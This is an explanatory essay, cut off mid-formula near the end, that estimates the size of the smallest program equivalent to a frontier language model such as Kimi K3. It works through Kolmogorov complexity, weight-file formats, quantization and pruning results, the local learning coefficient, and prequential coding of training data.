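# How large would a program equivalent to a frontier language model be?

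## What counts as an equivalent program, and how its size is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. A chatbot repeats this calculation, each time picking one fragment and adding it to the text. The program consists of a short routine that programmers wrote and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that an automatic training procedure set. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download the model, which makes it a convenient reference for questions about size.

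No one knows how small a program could be and still do the same job as a frontier model. Engineers care because storage and memory cost money. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, care because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers, but a person might be able to check a shorter or better organised equivalent. Some partial results give an upper limit on the size of the smallest equivalent program, because someone has a working program of that size. A few give a lower limit, and many give neither. Telling them apart requires care about what "equivalent" and "size" mean.

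### The model as code plus parameters

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Karpathy, implements a complete language model and its training procedure in 200 lines of Python. The model has 4,192 parameters and learns from about 32,000 first names to produce new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan".

The program first splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In microgpt the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, while large models use chunks of words and a vocabulary of around 100,000. For each token, the program looks up one row in a table of parameters, and for the token's position it looks up a row in a second table. It adds the two rows to get a vector, a list of 16 numbers in microgpt, which the rest of the program works on.

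It does so in layers, each with two blocks. Only the attention block passes information from earlier tokens to the current one. Three matrices (grids of parameters) turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The program compares the current query with every key so far and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. A fourth matrix processes the average, and the program adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on the current token alone. One matrix expands the vector's 16 numbers to 64, the program sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix reduces the 64 to 16, which the program also adds to the vector. After the last layer, a final matrix produces one score per vocabulary entry, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate numbers,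 called activations, change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed.

The four attention matrices of microgpt hold 1,024 parameters and the two MLP matrices hold 2,048. The remaining 1,120 are in the tables and the final matrix. Karpathy lists many changes between microgpt and a production model, including vectors of more than 10,000 entries and more than 100 layers, but none that alters the core algorithm. The code grows far less than the parameters do. An earlier Karpathy project, *llm.c*, trains GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with up to 1.6 billion parameters, in about 1,000 lines of C. Kimi K3 contains newer kinds of block that would lengthen the routine, but any plausible number of lines would be small compared with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the parameters account for almost all of the program's size.

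### Grades of equivalence

The strictest standard is exact equivalence, which requires the same output on every possible input. For a language model, that output is the list of probabilities, because the text itself depends on random draws. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, treat a model's scores as fractions, which lets a program compute the network's function exactly. In practice, engineers don't hold even the model itself to this standard. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the same parameters on two machines can give probabilities that differ in the last digits.

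A program is approximately equivalent to a model if its error stays within a stated limit on a stated set of inputs. One common measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 adds one bit and a token with probability 1/8 adds three. Two models can have the same average loss on ordinary text and still make different predictions. If one gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/4 and 1, both have a total loss of two bits, but they disagree about both tokens. A stricter test compares the models' probabilities directly, often by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from using the substitute's probabilities instead of the original's on text drawn from the original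 model. It is zero only if the two agree.

One can also require only equal success on tasks, which seems to be what users care about. But a program can meet this standard on a fixed test just by storing the answers. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each. An answer key for these questions takes 396 bits and would score 100%. The tasks therefore have to be new, and the set of inputs matters as much as the permitted error. Equal loss does not guarantee equal success on tasks, because a skill that affects one token in a million barely changes the average loss.

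Adding two-digit numbers shows how the choice of grade affects program size. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. A lookup table that lists their sums in a fixed order needs 8 bits for each, or 64,800 bits. The Python expression `lambda a,b:a+b` computes the same sums and has 14 characters, or 112 bits. The two are exactly equivalent on these inputs, but the table is nearly 600 times as long. For ten-digit numbers, the table would have 8.1 × 10¹⁹ rows, while the expression would still have 14 characters.

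Now suppose we want to copy a trained network that adds correctly except on 81 of the pairs, where it gives arbitrary wrong answers. An exact copy has to reproduce these mistakes. Identifying one of the 8,100 pairs takes 13 bits and recording its wrong sum takes another 8, so the exceptions add 81 × 21 = 1,701 bits, plus a little code for consulting the list. That makes the copy at least sixteen times as long as the rule. If agreement on 99% of the pairs is enough, the 112-bit rule will do, and it adds more accurately than the network. Much of the uncertainty about frontier models involves the same distinction between rules and exceptions. Their parameters encode both, and the exceptions include useful facts as well as accidents of training.

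A full lookup table for Kimi K3 would be impossible to build. NVIDIA lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a maximum input of 1,048,576 tokens, so the number of different full-length inputs has about 5.5 million digits. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters are already an extreme compression of that table.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) measures the sizes of tiny neural networks for several artificial languages. It takes networks that reproduce the true next-symbol probabilities, some of them built by hand, and then uses an evolutionary search to find networks that minimise the bits for the network plus the bits for the data. For a toy fragment of English ("dogs think that dogs sleep"), the hand-built network took 870 bits, and the search found one of 414 bits with a test loss 2% above the optimum. For nested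 addition formulas, the network shrank from 967 bits to 431 with no rise in test loss, which means that much of the hand-built network was unnecessary. We can therefore learn little from that reduction about how many extra bits it takes to reproduce the probabilities exactly.

The 2% figure also makes the shorter English network look better than it is. That network gave probability zero to at least one continuation that the grammar allows, which makes its loss infinite. The experimenters replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to get a finite score. The two networks are close in average loss after this replacement, but not on any test that compares their probabilities as ratios.

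### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write it down so that a given machine can rebuild it. This length depends on the code. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. A computer that stores every weight as a 32-bit number uses 32 bits for either one.

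If the object is a body of text, a model offers a way to describe it in two parts: first the model, then the text in a code based on the model's probabilities, where each token costs its loss in bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard formula:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

H is a candidate model, L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and the last term is the number of bits needed to encode the text x once the model is known. A larger model is worth having if it saves more bits on the text than it adds to L(H). L(H) alone measures the size of an equivalent program.

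Kolmogorov complexity avoids having to choose a code by allowing every possible program. For a string x, it is K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }, the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose machine U print x and stop. The first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to write out, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their complexity is small.

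For a language model, one can measure the shortest program that prints the file of parameters or the shortest program that computes the model's function. Shaw and colleagues define the complexity of a function as the second of these lengths. A program that prints the file also computes the function once the fixed routine is added, so an upper bound for the file, plus the length of that routine, is an upper bound for the function. An upper bound for the function may be too low for the file, because different files can compute the same function. For example, the 64 intermediate numbers in microgpt's MLP can be put in any of 64! orders, and if the rows and columns of the two matrices are reordered to match, the function stays the same apart from rounding. Up to 296 bits of the file therefore record an order that doesn't affect the function. The excess is small here, but Finzi and colleagues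 warn that storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, especially when a large model is trained on little data.

The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A machine that runs only C can run the shortest Python program for an object if we put a Python interpreter written in C in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. A C interpreter written in Python gives the same kind of bound in the other direction.

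That amount can still be large. The standard Python interpreter, which *llm.c* does without, takes up 107 megabytes, a generous estimate of how much a change of language could add. Kimi K3 would fill 350 gigabytes even at one bit per parameter, and 107 megabytes is 0.03% of that. But microgpt's parameters take up only 34 kilobytes at 64 bits each, far less than the interpreter. Absolute complexity is therefore a sensible notion for frontier models but close to meaningless for toy models, where a comparison such as 870 bits against 414 holds only within one fixed encoding.

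The length of a compressed file plus its decompressor is an upper bound on the file's complexity. No comparable method works for lower bounds. Trying all programs in order of length fails because some run forever, and no general test identifies them. In fact, no program can compute the complexity K of every string. If a program of m bits could, a short loop around it could go through all strings and print the first one with a complexity above 10m bits. For any sizeable m, the loop and program together would be far shorter than 10m bits, yet they would print a string that no program of 10m bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

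In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin extended this to proofs. He showed that any given formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds L. Finzi and colleagues put L at often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, whereas frontier models contain terabytes of information. So if running time does not count, no proof from the usual axioms can rule out an equivalent of Kimi K3 that fits on a page, though hardly anyone believes such a program exists.

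Weaker lower bounds are still possible. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million n-bit strings can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. If a model has memorised a million coin flips, any program that also reproduces them almost certainly needs about a million bits, though nobody can prove it for that particular sequence. Shaw and colleagues instead use a version of complexity that counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. This version is computable because every trial ends. But the number of candidate programs doubles with each extra bit, so exhaustive search cannot reach programs anywhere near the size of a real model.

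### Bits, lines and parts

The theory counts bits. Programmers count lines, and researchers who take networks apart count the parts they find.

Lines are a familiar measure of program size. On 30 June 2026, the technology writer sk ran four counting tools on a pre-release of Linux 7.2, the core of the operating system on most servers (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). A plain count of every line in every file gave 43.2 million. Two tools that recognise programming languages gave 42.6 million, of which about 32.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines. The fourth, cloc, gave 40.4 million because it skips one type of file by default. *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026) nevertheless credits the 43 million figure to cloc.

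Google's code is much larger. Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, report two billion lines in nine million source files as of January 2015. Kimi K3 has 1,400 parameters for each of those lines and about 86,000 for each line of code in Linux.

Such ratios give only a rough sense of scale. The Linux source comes to 1.6 gigabytes, or roughly 300 bits per line. At that rate Google's two billion lines would fill about 75 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 86 terabytes in the repository, which also holds documentation, configuration and data files. Lines also differ in the work they do. The largest driver in Linux, for AMD graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines, and much of the AMD code consists of machine-generated register definitions, which are in effect a table of numbers. The line in microgpt that multiplies a vector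 by a matrix is the same whether the matrix holds 256 numbers or 256 million, so a line count is informative only if one also knows how much data the lines use.

The number of parts is an even looser measure of size, because a low count may just mean that each part is large. Abudy and colleagues point out that a single weight, given enough digits, could encode an entire body of text, so even "one parameter" has no fixed size. If a part is a direction in a model's activations, and the activation vectors have 10,000 entries, each part takes 10,000 numbers to write down, and a million parts take ten billion. A description that works as a program also has to state which parts act on which, and how strongly, and naming one part among a million takes 20 bits.

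### Small, fast and readable programs

The shortest program is rarely practical to run. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game fits on a few pages and plays perfectly, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. Finzi and colleagues discuss a related case, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the learning method are both short, so under classical theory the large network that results contains almost no information. They consider this "clearly missing the mark". The natural reply is to count only programs that run within a time limit, because the network contains the results of a long computation that anyone with only the short description would have to repeat.

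Much of the code in ordinary AI software is also there to make it run fast. The libraries behind production models do the same mathematics as microgpt, but with far more code, because they process millions of numbers in parallel instead of one at a time.

A program's size doesn't determine how easy it is to read. Compressing a file makes it smaller but harder to read, and about 4.85 million lines of Linux are comments, which have no effect on how it runs. A programmer can work through the 200 lines of microgpt in an afternoon and still not know why the trained model gives one invented name a higher probability than another, because that depends on the model's 4,192 numbers. Someone who wants to check a frontier model might accept an equivalent program larger than the weight file if its parts were named and could be tested separately. A much smaller program found by automatic search could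 be as hard to understand as the model it replaced.

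## The weight file of Kimi K3, before and after compression

Kimi K3's downloadable weight file and the software that runs it together form a program equivalent to Kimi K3, so their combined size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest equivalent program. Any smaller file that gives the same output would lower that limit, as would a short enough recipe for repeating the training.

The count must include everything in the decoder. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes one safety classifier in 80 bits, but its decoder already contains the 8-billion-parameter model that those bits adjust. Kimi K3's decoder is just ordinary software, which is tiny compared with the model's weights.

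### 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common precision for training. But Moonshot AI publishes the model only in a four-bit format called MXFP4, as AtomicChat notes in *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

MXFP4 divides the weights into groups of 32. Each group shares an 8-bit scale factor, which is a power of two. Each weight is stored in 4 bits, as a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. To recover a weight, the software multiplies its magnitude by the scale factor and applies the sign. If the largest weight in a group is 0.045, the scale factor is 1/128, and 0.045 becomes 6/128, or 0.0469. A weight of 0.010 becomes 1.5/128, or 0.0117, and a weight of 0.001 becomes zero. The scale factor adds 8/32 = 0.25 bits per weight, for a total of 4.25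 bits, so 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.49 terabytes.

The actual download is slightly larger. A copy of the release on Hugging Face has 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes. It is larger because Moonshot AI used MXFP4 only for blocks called experts and kept everything else at 16 bits, according to *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* by Unsloth (2026), a company that publishes compressed versions of open models. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page by the Hugging Face user GrEarl (2026), lists 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters in the experts. At 4.25 bits each, these take up 1.45 terabytes. The others, just under 60 billion, take up a little over 0.1 terabytes at 16 bits each, and the two sizes add up to the download's total.

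Moonshot AI applied the four-bit rounding during training, starting at the stage where the model learns from example answers, so later training steps could compensate for rounding errors. The four-bit file is the model people use, not a degraded copy of a better public model, so the ceiling for an exact equivalent is 1.56 terabytes, or 12.5 trillion bits.

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts. In 92 of its 93 layers, 896 separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the single MLP in microgpt. For each token, a small component called the router picks 16 of these experts, while 2 further shared experts process every token. The dimensions that Moonshot AI gives imply that each expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion, which matches GrEarl's count. For a given token, 104 billion parameters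 are active. About 49 billion of these are in the 16 chosen experts in each layer, and the rest are in the parts that every token uses.

A program that only had to process one token could leave out the other 880 experts in each layer, but the next token may need some of them. qtum (2026), another Hugging Face user with a *Kimi K3 GGUF* page, ran about 122,000 tokens of code, English, Chinese and other text through the model and counted how often the router picked each expert. In layer 40, the busiest expert processed 57,948 tokens and the least busy one 52. About one expert in 896 received no tokens. An exact copy therefore needs all the experts, or something that computes the same functions. A server running the model also has to store all of them, even though each token uses only a few, as Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) point out in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale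 Mixture-of-Experts*.

Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 as the first open model of its size, and Lee and colleagues put recent open mixture-of-experts models at 750 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights became available in October, has one trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July the Chinese company MiniMax was planning an open model with 2.7 trillion, according to *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026), which would make it slightly smaller than Kimi K3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate the ceiling on the size of an equivalent program, although one exists for the same reason as for Kimi K3.

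### Lossless coding

A lossless code shortens the file without changing a single weight, so the result is still exactly equivalent. For 16-bit weights the savings are substantial. The usual format, BF16, has one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and seven for the mantissa m, and it represents the number

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/128)

The exponent gives the weight's rough size, as a power of two, and the mantissa supplies the finer digits.

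Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but most weights in a trained network are of similar size. Suppose they follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1/64. Then 57% of them lie between 1/128 and 1/32 in absolute value and have one of two exponents. Another 28% have one of the next two smaller exponents. A Huffman code saves space by giving short codewords to common exponents and long ones to rare exponents. The average codeword length can't be less than the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each exponent. For this bell curve, the entropy is about 2.5 bits.

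*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) gives 2 to 3 bits for the exponent of each weight in real networks, about 1 bit for the sign, and 6 to 7 bits for the mantissa, whose digits are close to random. It puts the total at roughly 10 to 12 bits per weight. The decoding table takes only about 3.5 kilobytes.

By proportion, such a code would shrink a 16-bit version of Kimi K3 from 5.6 terabytes to between 3.5 and 4.2, still more than twice the size of the real download. The four-bit format leaves much less to remove. Coding the parameters that remain at 16 bits would save 30 to 40 gigabytes. The scale factors in MXFP4 are also exponents, and if they carry only about 3 bits of information instead of 8, coding them would save about 50 gigabytes more. Together, these savings would be about 6% of the file, though this is a rough estimate, not a measurement.

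### Rounding below four bits

To get far below 1.5 terabytes, engineers have to change the weights. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If ΔW is the error in a weight matrix and x is the input, the output changes by ΔW·x, so an error matters more if it multiplies an input that is usually large. Compression software can run sample text through the model, record the average squared size of each input and use these averages to decide which errors to avoid. Engineers also use more bits for the parameters that every token uses. qtum left the router at 32 bits, because a small error there can send a token to the wrong expert.

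Unsloth made several versions of Kimi K3 in this way and compared them with the original. The bits per parameter below are averages over the whole file.

| File size | Bits per parameter | Perplexity | KL divergence (bits per token) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (original) | 4.5 | 1.46 | 0 | 100% |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 90% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 0.55 | 84% |
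| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 0.81 | 79% |

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. The original's loss is 0.54 bits per token on this text, and the smallest version's is 1.37, about two and a half times as much. Unsloth nevertheless calls the smallest version "surprisingly usable". Each file's size is an upper bound on the size of a program that approximates the original with the error in that file's row. For example, 861 gigabytes are enough if a KL divergence of 0.26 bits per token on Unsloth's test text is acceptable.

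Two files of similar size can differ greatly in quality. Unsloth reports that another group's 619-gigabyte version has a perplexity of 54.6, while its own 594-gigabyte version has 2.58. GrEarl made a 929-gigabyte version and later reduced the average error in its expert weights from 33% to 28% by searching more thoroughly for good scale factors, without changing the file size. The table therefore reflects how skillfully the model was compressed as well as how much information it contains, and better methods could reduce the size in every row.

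In their smallest files, Unsloth and qtum store most experts in a format that uses fewer than two bits per weight. The format allows each weight three possible values, roughly −1, 0 and 1, and encodes eight weights at a time. Eight such weights can form 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns, but the format keeps only 2,048 of them, so an 11-bit number can identify each pattern. That is 1.375 bits per weight, which scale factors and small corrections raise to 1.5625.

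qtum also tried a format that stores only the sign of each weight, plus one shared magnitude for every 128 weights. This takes 1.125 bits per weight and shrank the file to 501 gigabytes, but the perplexity rose to about 500,000. A program that gave all 160,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 160,000, so the compressed model was worse than uniform guessing. qtum points out that such formats suit models whose developers train them at that precision from the start. In that case training can find weights that work without separate magnitudes. Rounding a finished model gives it no such chance.

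In principle, a code can store weights in less than one bit each, on average, if nearly all of them have the same value. If 90% of the weights were zero and the rest were split evenly between −1 and 1, the entropy would be 0.57 bits per weight. But rounding that many weights to zero amounts to pruning, because it removes most of the model's weights.

### Removing weights, experts and directions

Pruning removes parameters altogether. Rounding alone had not brought Kimi K3 below 512 gibibytes, the memory of some large workstations, so qtum also pruned it. qtum summed the squared activations inside each expert on the sample text, then deleted the 64 experts with the lowest sums in each layer. The deleted experts accounted for 0.6% of that layer's total in the median layer and 2% in the worst. Pruning shrank the file from 580 to 540 gigabytes, about 1.6 bits per original parameter.

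On Wikipedia articles, the perplexity was 1.35 for the original, 1.92 after rounding and 1.96 after removing the experts. qtum considers the increase from 1.92 to 1.96 statistically insignificant, but the evidence for this is thin because the test covered only 12 passages of 512 tokens. Both versions also processed the same passages, so treating their margins of error as independent probably overstates the uncertainty about the difference. A perplexity of 1.35 is so low that the original has probably memorised much of the text, in which case the test mostly measures recall.

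A bigger problem is that experts idle on the sample text may matter elsewhere, such as in a language the sample barely covers. An English test of the model would not reveal damage to its performance in that language. To guard against this, qtum raised the share of Chinese in the sample, warning that underrepresented material gets "silently sacrificed" in models with many experts.

Lee and colleagues pruned individual weights inside the experts of Kimi-K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model with one trillion parameters. Their method, MoESQ, deletes half the expert weights and rounds the rest to four bits. It keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in every group of eight weights, a pattern that recent NVIDIA chips can process quickly. MoESQ chooses the pairs and adjusts the remaining weights at the same time, in repeated small steps that bring each expert's output on sample inputs closer to the original.

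Four-bit rounding alone kept 99.4% of the original's average score on six benchmarks. When half the expert weights were also removed, MoESQ kept 96.1%, while three older methods kept between 82% and 91%. Smaller models lost more under the same compression. MoESQ kept 93.7% for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and 89.3% for one with 30 billion. Some of the loss comes from the activations, which were also rounded to four bits, rather than from the stored weights.

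This format takes a little over 2.5 bits per original expert weight, including the patterns and scale factors. By proportion, Kimi K3 would fill about one terabyte in this format, more than Unsloth's 861-gigabyte version, but the format's attraction is its speed.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. An expert matrix in Kimi K3 has 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, about 11 million. Two factors of sizes 3,584 × r and r × 3,072 have 6,656 × r numbers in total, so halving the size requires a rank r of 827. With r above 1,654, the factors are larger than the original matrix. The standard method, singular value decomposition, keeps the r directions in which the matrix stretches its input most and discards the others. It works well if a few directions account for most of the stretching.

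Xu measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared stretch factors divided by the largest squared stretch factor. It equals 1 if the matrix has only one direction and the full rank if all directions have equal stretch factors. Xu tested four low-rank methods on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, looking for formulas that predict the drop in accuracy. The best formula was the product of the stable rank and the share of parameters kept. For one method, the correlation between this formula's predictions and the measured results was 0.89 in attention layers and 0.84 in MLP layers. For plain singular value decomposition, no formula had a correlation above 0.28 across all layers. The largest of these models is a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and the results give no upper bound for it.

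### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with redundant parameters, suggests a way to measure how compressible a trained network is without trying every compression method. The measure is based on the region of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the trained network's. If this region is large, one can store the parameters imprecisely and stay inside it. As ε gets smaller, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. λ is d/2 when all d parameters matter independently, and lower when the parameters can change in some directions without affecting the loss.

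Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to the number of bits. Rounding every parameter to a grid with spacing h divides the space of possible networks into cells of volume h^d. If the largest acceptable cell has about the same volume as the low-loss region, then h^d = ε^λ. The number of bits per parameter is therefore

log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

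With a tolerance of ε = 1/1,024, a network in which every parameter matters needs 5 bits per parameter. If λ is a tenth as large, half a bit per parameter is enough. This derivation is informal, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge, because a cubic cell doesn't fit inside a long, thin region of the same volume.

They also prove that, for n independent data points, some two-part code for a model and its data is about λ log n longer than the ideal, compared with (d/2) log n if all parameters matter. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the source of the data exactly, which is unlikely to be true of human text.

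They tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. For each saved copy, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Separately, they estimated λ by making small random changes to the parameters and averaging the rise in loss. Over a large part of training, a straight line fit the two measurements with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, though the fits leave out some of the saved copies. During training, the estimated λ grew and the models became harder to compress.

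A rise in loss of 0.5 is large. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise multiplies perplexity by 1.65, about as much as in Unsloth's 649-gigabyte version of Kimi K3. Urdshals and colleagues got similar results with other tolerances, but they caution that their estimates of λ depend on the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values. Even an exact λ would not give a minimum size, because the theorem guarantees that a code of a certain length exists but doesn't rule out shorter ones. The experiments do give a reason to expect that longer training leaves less room for compression, and this probably applies to Kimi K3 too.

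### Equal scores and different programs

The individual scores of Kimi-K2.5 in Lee and colleagues' tests suggest that a compressed model can keep "96% of the accuracy" and still be a substantially different program. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 94.4% to 88.7% under MoESQ, so the proportion of wrong answers doubled, from 5.6% to 11.3%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the score rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.4%.

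The contrast is greater for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. OBR, an older method, raised its WinoGrande score from 76.2% to 78.9% but lowered its GSM8K score from 85.1% to 65.3%. After compression with JSQ, another older method, the model scored 82.4% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a short description, but only 4.6% on GSM8K. Testing only WinoGrande and HellaSwag would have missed the near-total loss of mathematical skill. Compression probably harms mathematics more because the model has to write out several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer.

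Even identical scores would be weak evidence that a compressed model is equivalent to the original, because the compressed model could miss 5% of the questions that the original got right and correctly answer another 5% that the original got wrong. Matching the original on every answer would also prove little, since a short answer key could do the same.

Average loss also doesn't establish that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. In Xu's low-rank experiments, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 for HellaSwag but only 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Casual use is even weaker evidence. Someone who ran GrEarl's version of Kimi K3 saw coherent answers and no damage, but GrEarl lists its equivalence to the original as "not measured".

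Unsloth's 861-gigabyte version has the same most likely token as the original at 90% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, the two would agree on 20 tokens in a row only 13% of the time. A user might still never notice if this version replaced the original, because many disagreements are probably harmless, such as a choice between synonyms, and two runs of the original also produce different texts.

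The KL divergence is the average evidence per token, in bits, that a text written by the original model came from the original and not from the compressed version. At Unsloth's figure of 0.26 bits per token, 40 tokens provide about 10 bits, or odds of roughly a thousand to one. If that figure also holds for text that Kimi K3 writes itself, a statistician with access to both sets of probabilities could typically tell the two programs apart from a couple of sentences.

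## The training run as a shorter description

Before training starts, a program fills a model's matrices with random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve. For a model of Kimi K3's size, these numbers take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and losslessly compressing their exponents would reduce this only to about 3.7 terabytes. Yet a few lines of code can regenerate all of them from one short number, the seed.

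This works because the numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random. JAX's generator (JAX is a machine learning library) encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who runs the same code with the same seed gets the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few kilobytes.

No ordinary compression program would find such a short description. Finzi and colleagues prove this for cryptographically secure generators and for all programs that run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Without the seed, such a program needs almost n bits on average to encode n bits of the generator's output.

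*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few pieces of data. The training code, the seed and those few pieces are enough to rebuild the model, so it must be highly compressible. But pruning and low-rank factorisation would typically fail to compress it, and the weights can be rounded only so far before the output changes. A compressed weight file can therefore be far larger than the shortest program with the same output.

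### Rebuilding Kimi K2 from its training data

The same recipe works for a fully trained model if it includes the training data. At each step, a program measures the loss on a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) points out that any random choices, such as the order of the texts, can come from an agreed seed. An exact copy also requires identical rounding at every step, because tiny differences can grow.

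For a frontier model, however, the data takes up more space than the weights. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), which has about one trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 160,000 takes log₂ 160,000 = 17.3 bits. The raw data therefore takes 15.5 × 10¹² × 17.3 = 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 34 terabytes, while the weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. A program that contains the data and repeats the training would be about 17 times as long as one that contains the weights.

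### Two-part and prequential codes

A good language model could compress those 34 terabytes, but the receiver would need the same model to decompress them. A two-part code therefore includes the model as well as the compressed data.

Blier and Ollivier looked at how many bits this takes for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The receiver has the 50,000 training images, and the sender must send their labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, for a total of 166,000 bits. An accurate network takes at least 428 million bits to send at 32 bits per parameter, and more than 14 million in the compressed version they cite. Even the compressed network takes far more bits to send than it could save on the labels.

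A prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential") transmits no parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, and the sender transmits the first few labels without using a model. Both sides then train on these labels in exactly the same way, and the sender uses the resulting predictions to encode the next batch. They repeat this until the receiver has every label and an exact copy of the trained network. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, this code took 45,300 bits to transmit the labels, 27% of the number needed without a model, and the final network classified 93% of new images correctly.

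A tiny model shows how the description gets shorter. Suppose the data is a string of seven ones, and the model gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one, where k is the number of ones among the n digits so far. The first digit gets a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and the seventh 7/8. The seven probabilities multiply to 1/8, so the string takes three bits to encode instead of seven. The first digit takes a full bit and the last only 0.19 bits.

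For a language model, each token lengthens the code by the model's loss on it just before training on it. The length of the whole code is the sum of these losses, or the area under the training-loss curve. This is an upper bound on the size of the data and the model together, and so also on the model alone, but a very loose one. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, and the prequential codes were longer than the parameters at 32 bits each. Much of any text is unpredictable, and the code has to include the unpredictable details even when the model no longer learns anything from them.

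### The area above the final loss

To isolate the model's share, one can subtract the number of bits that the finished model would need for the same data. In the example with seven ones, the finished model gives another one a probability of 8/9, so it would need 7 × log₂(9/8) = 1.2 bits for the string. The remaining 1.8 bits are an estimate of what the model has learned. Finzi and colleagues write this as

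|P| ≈ Σ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ]

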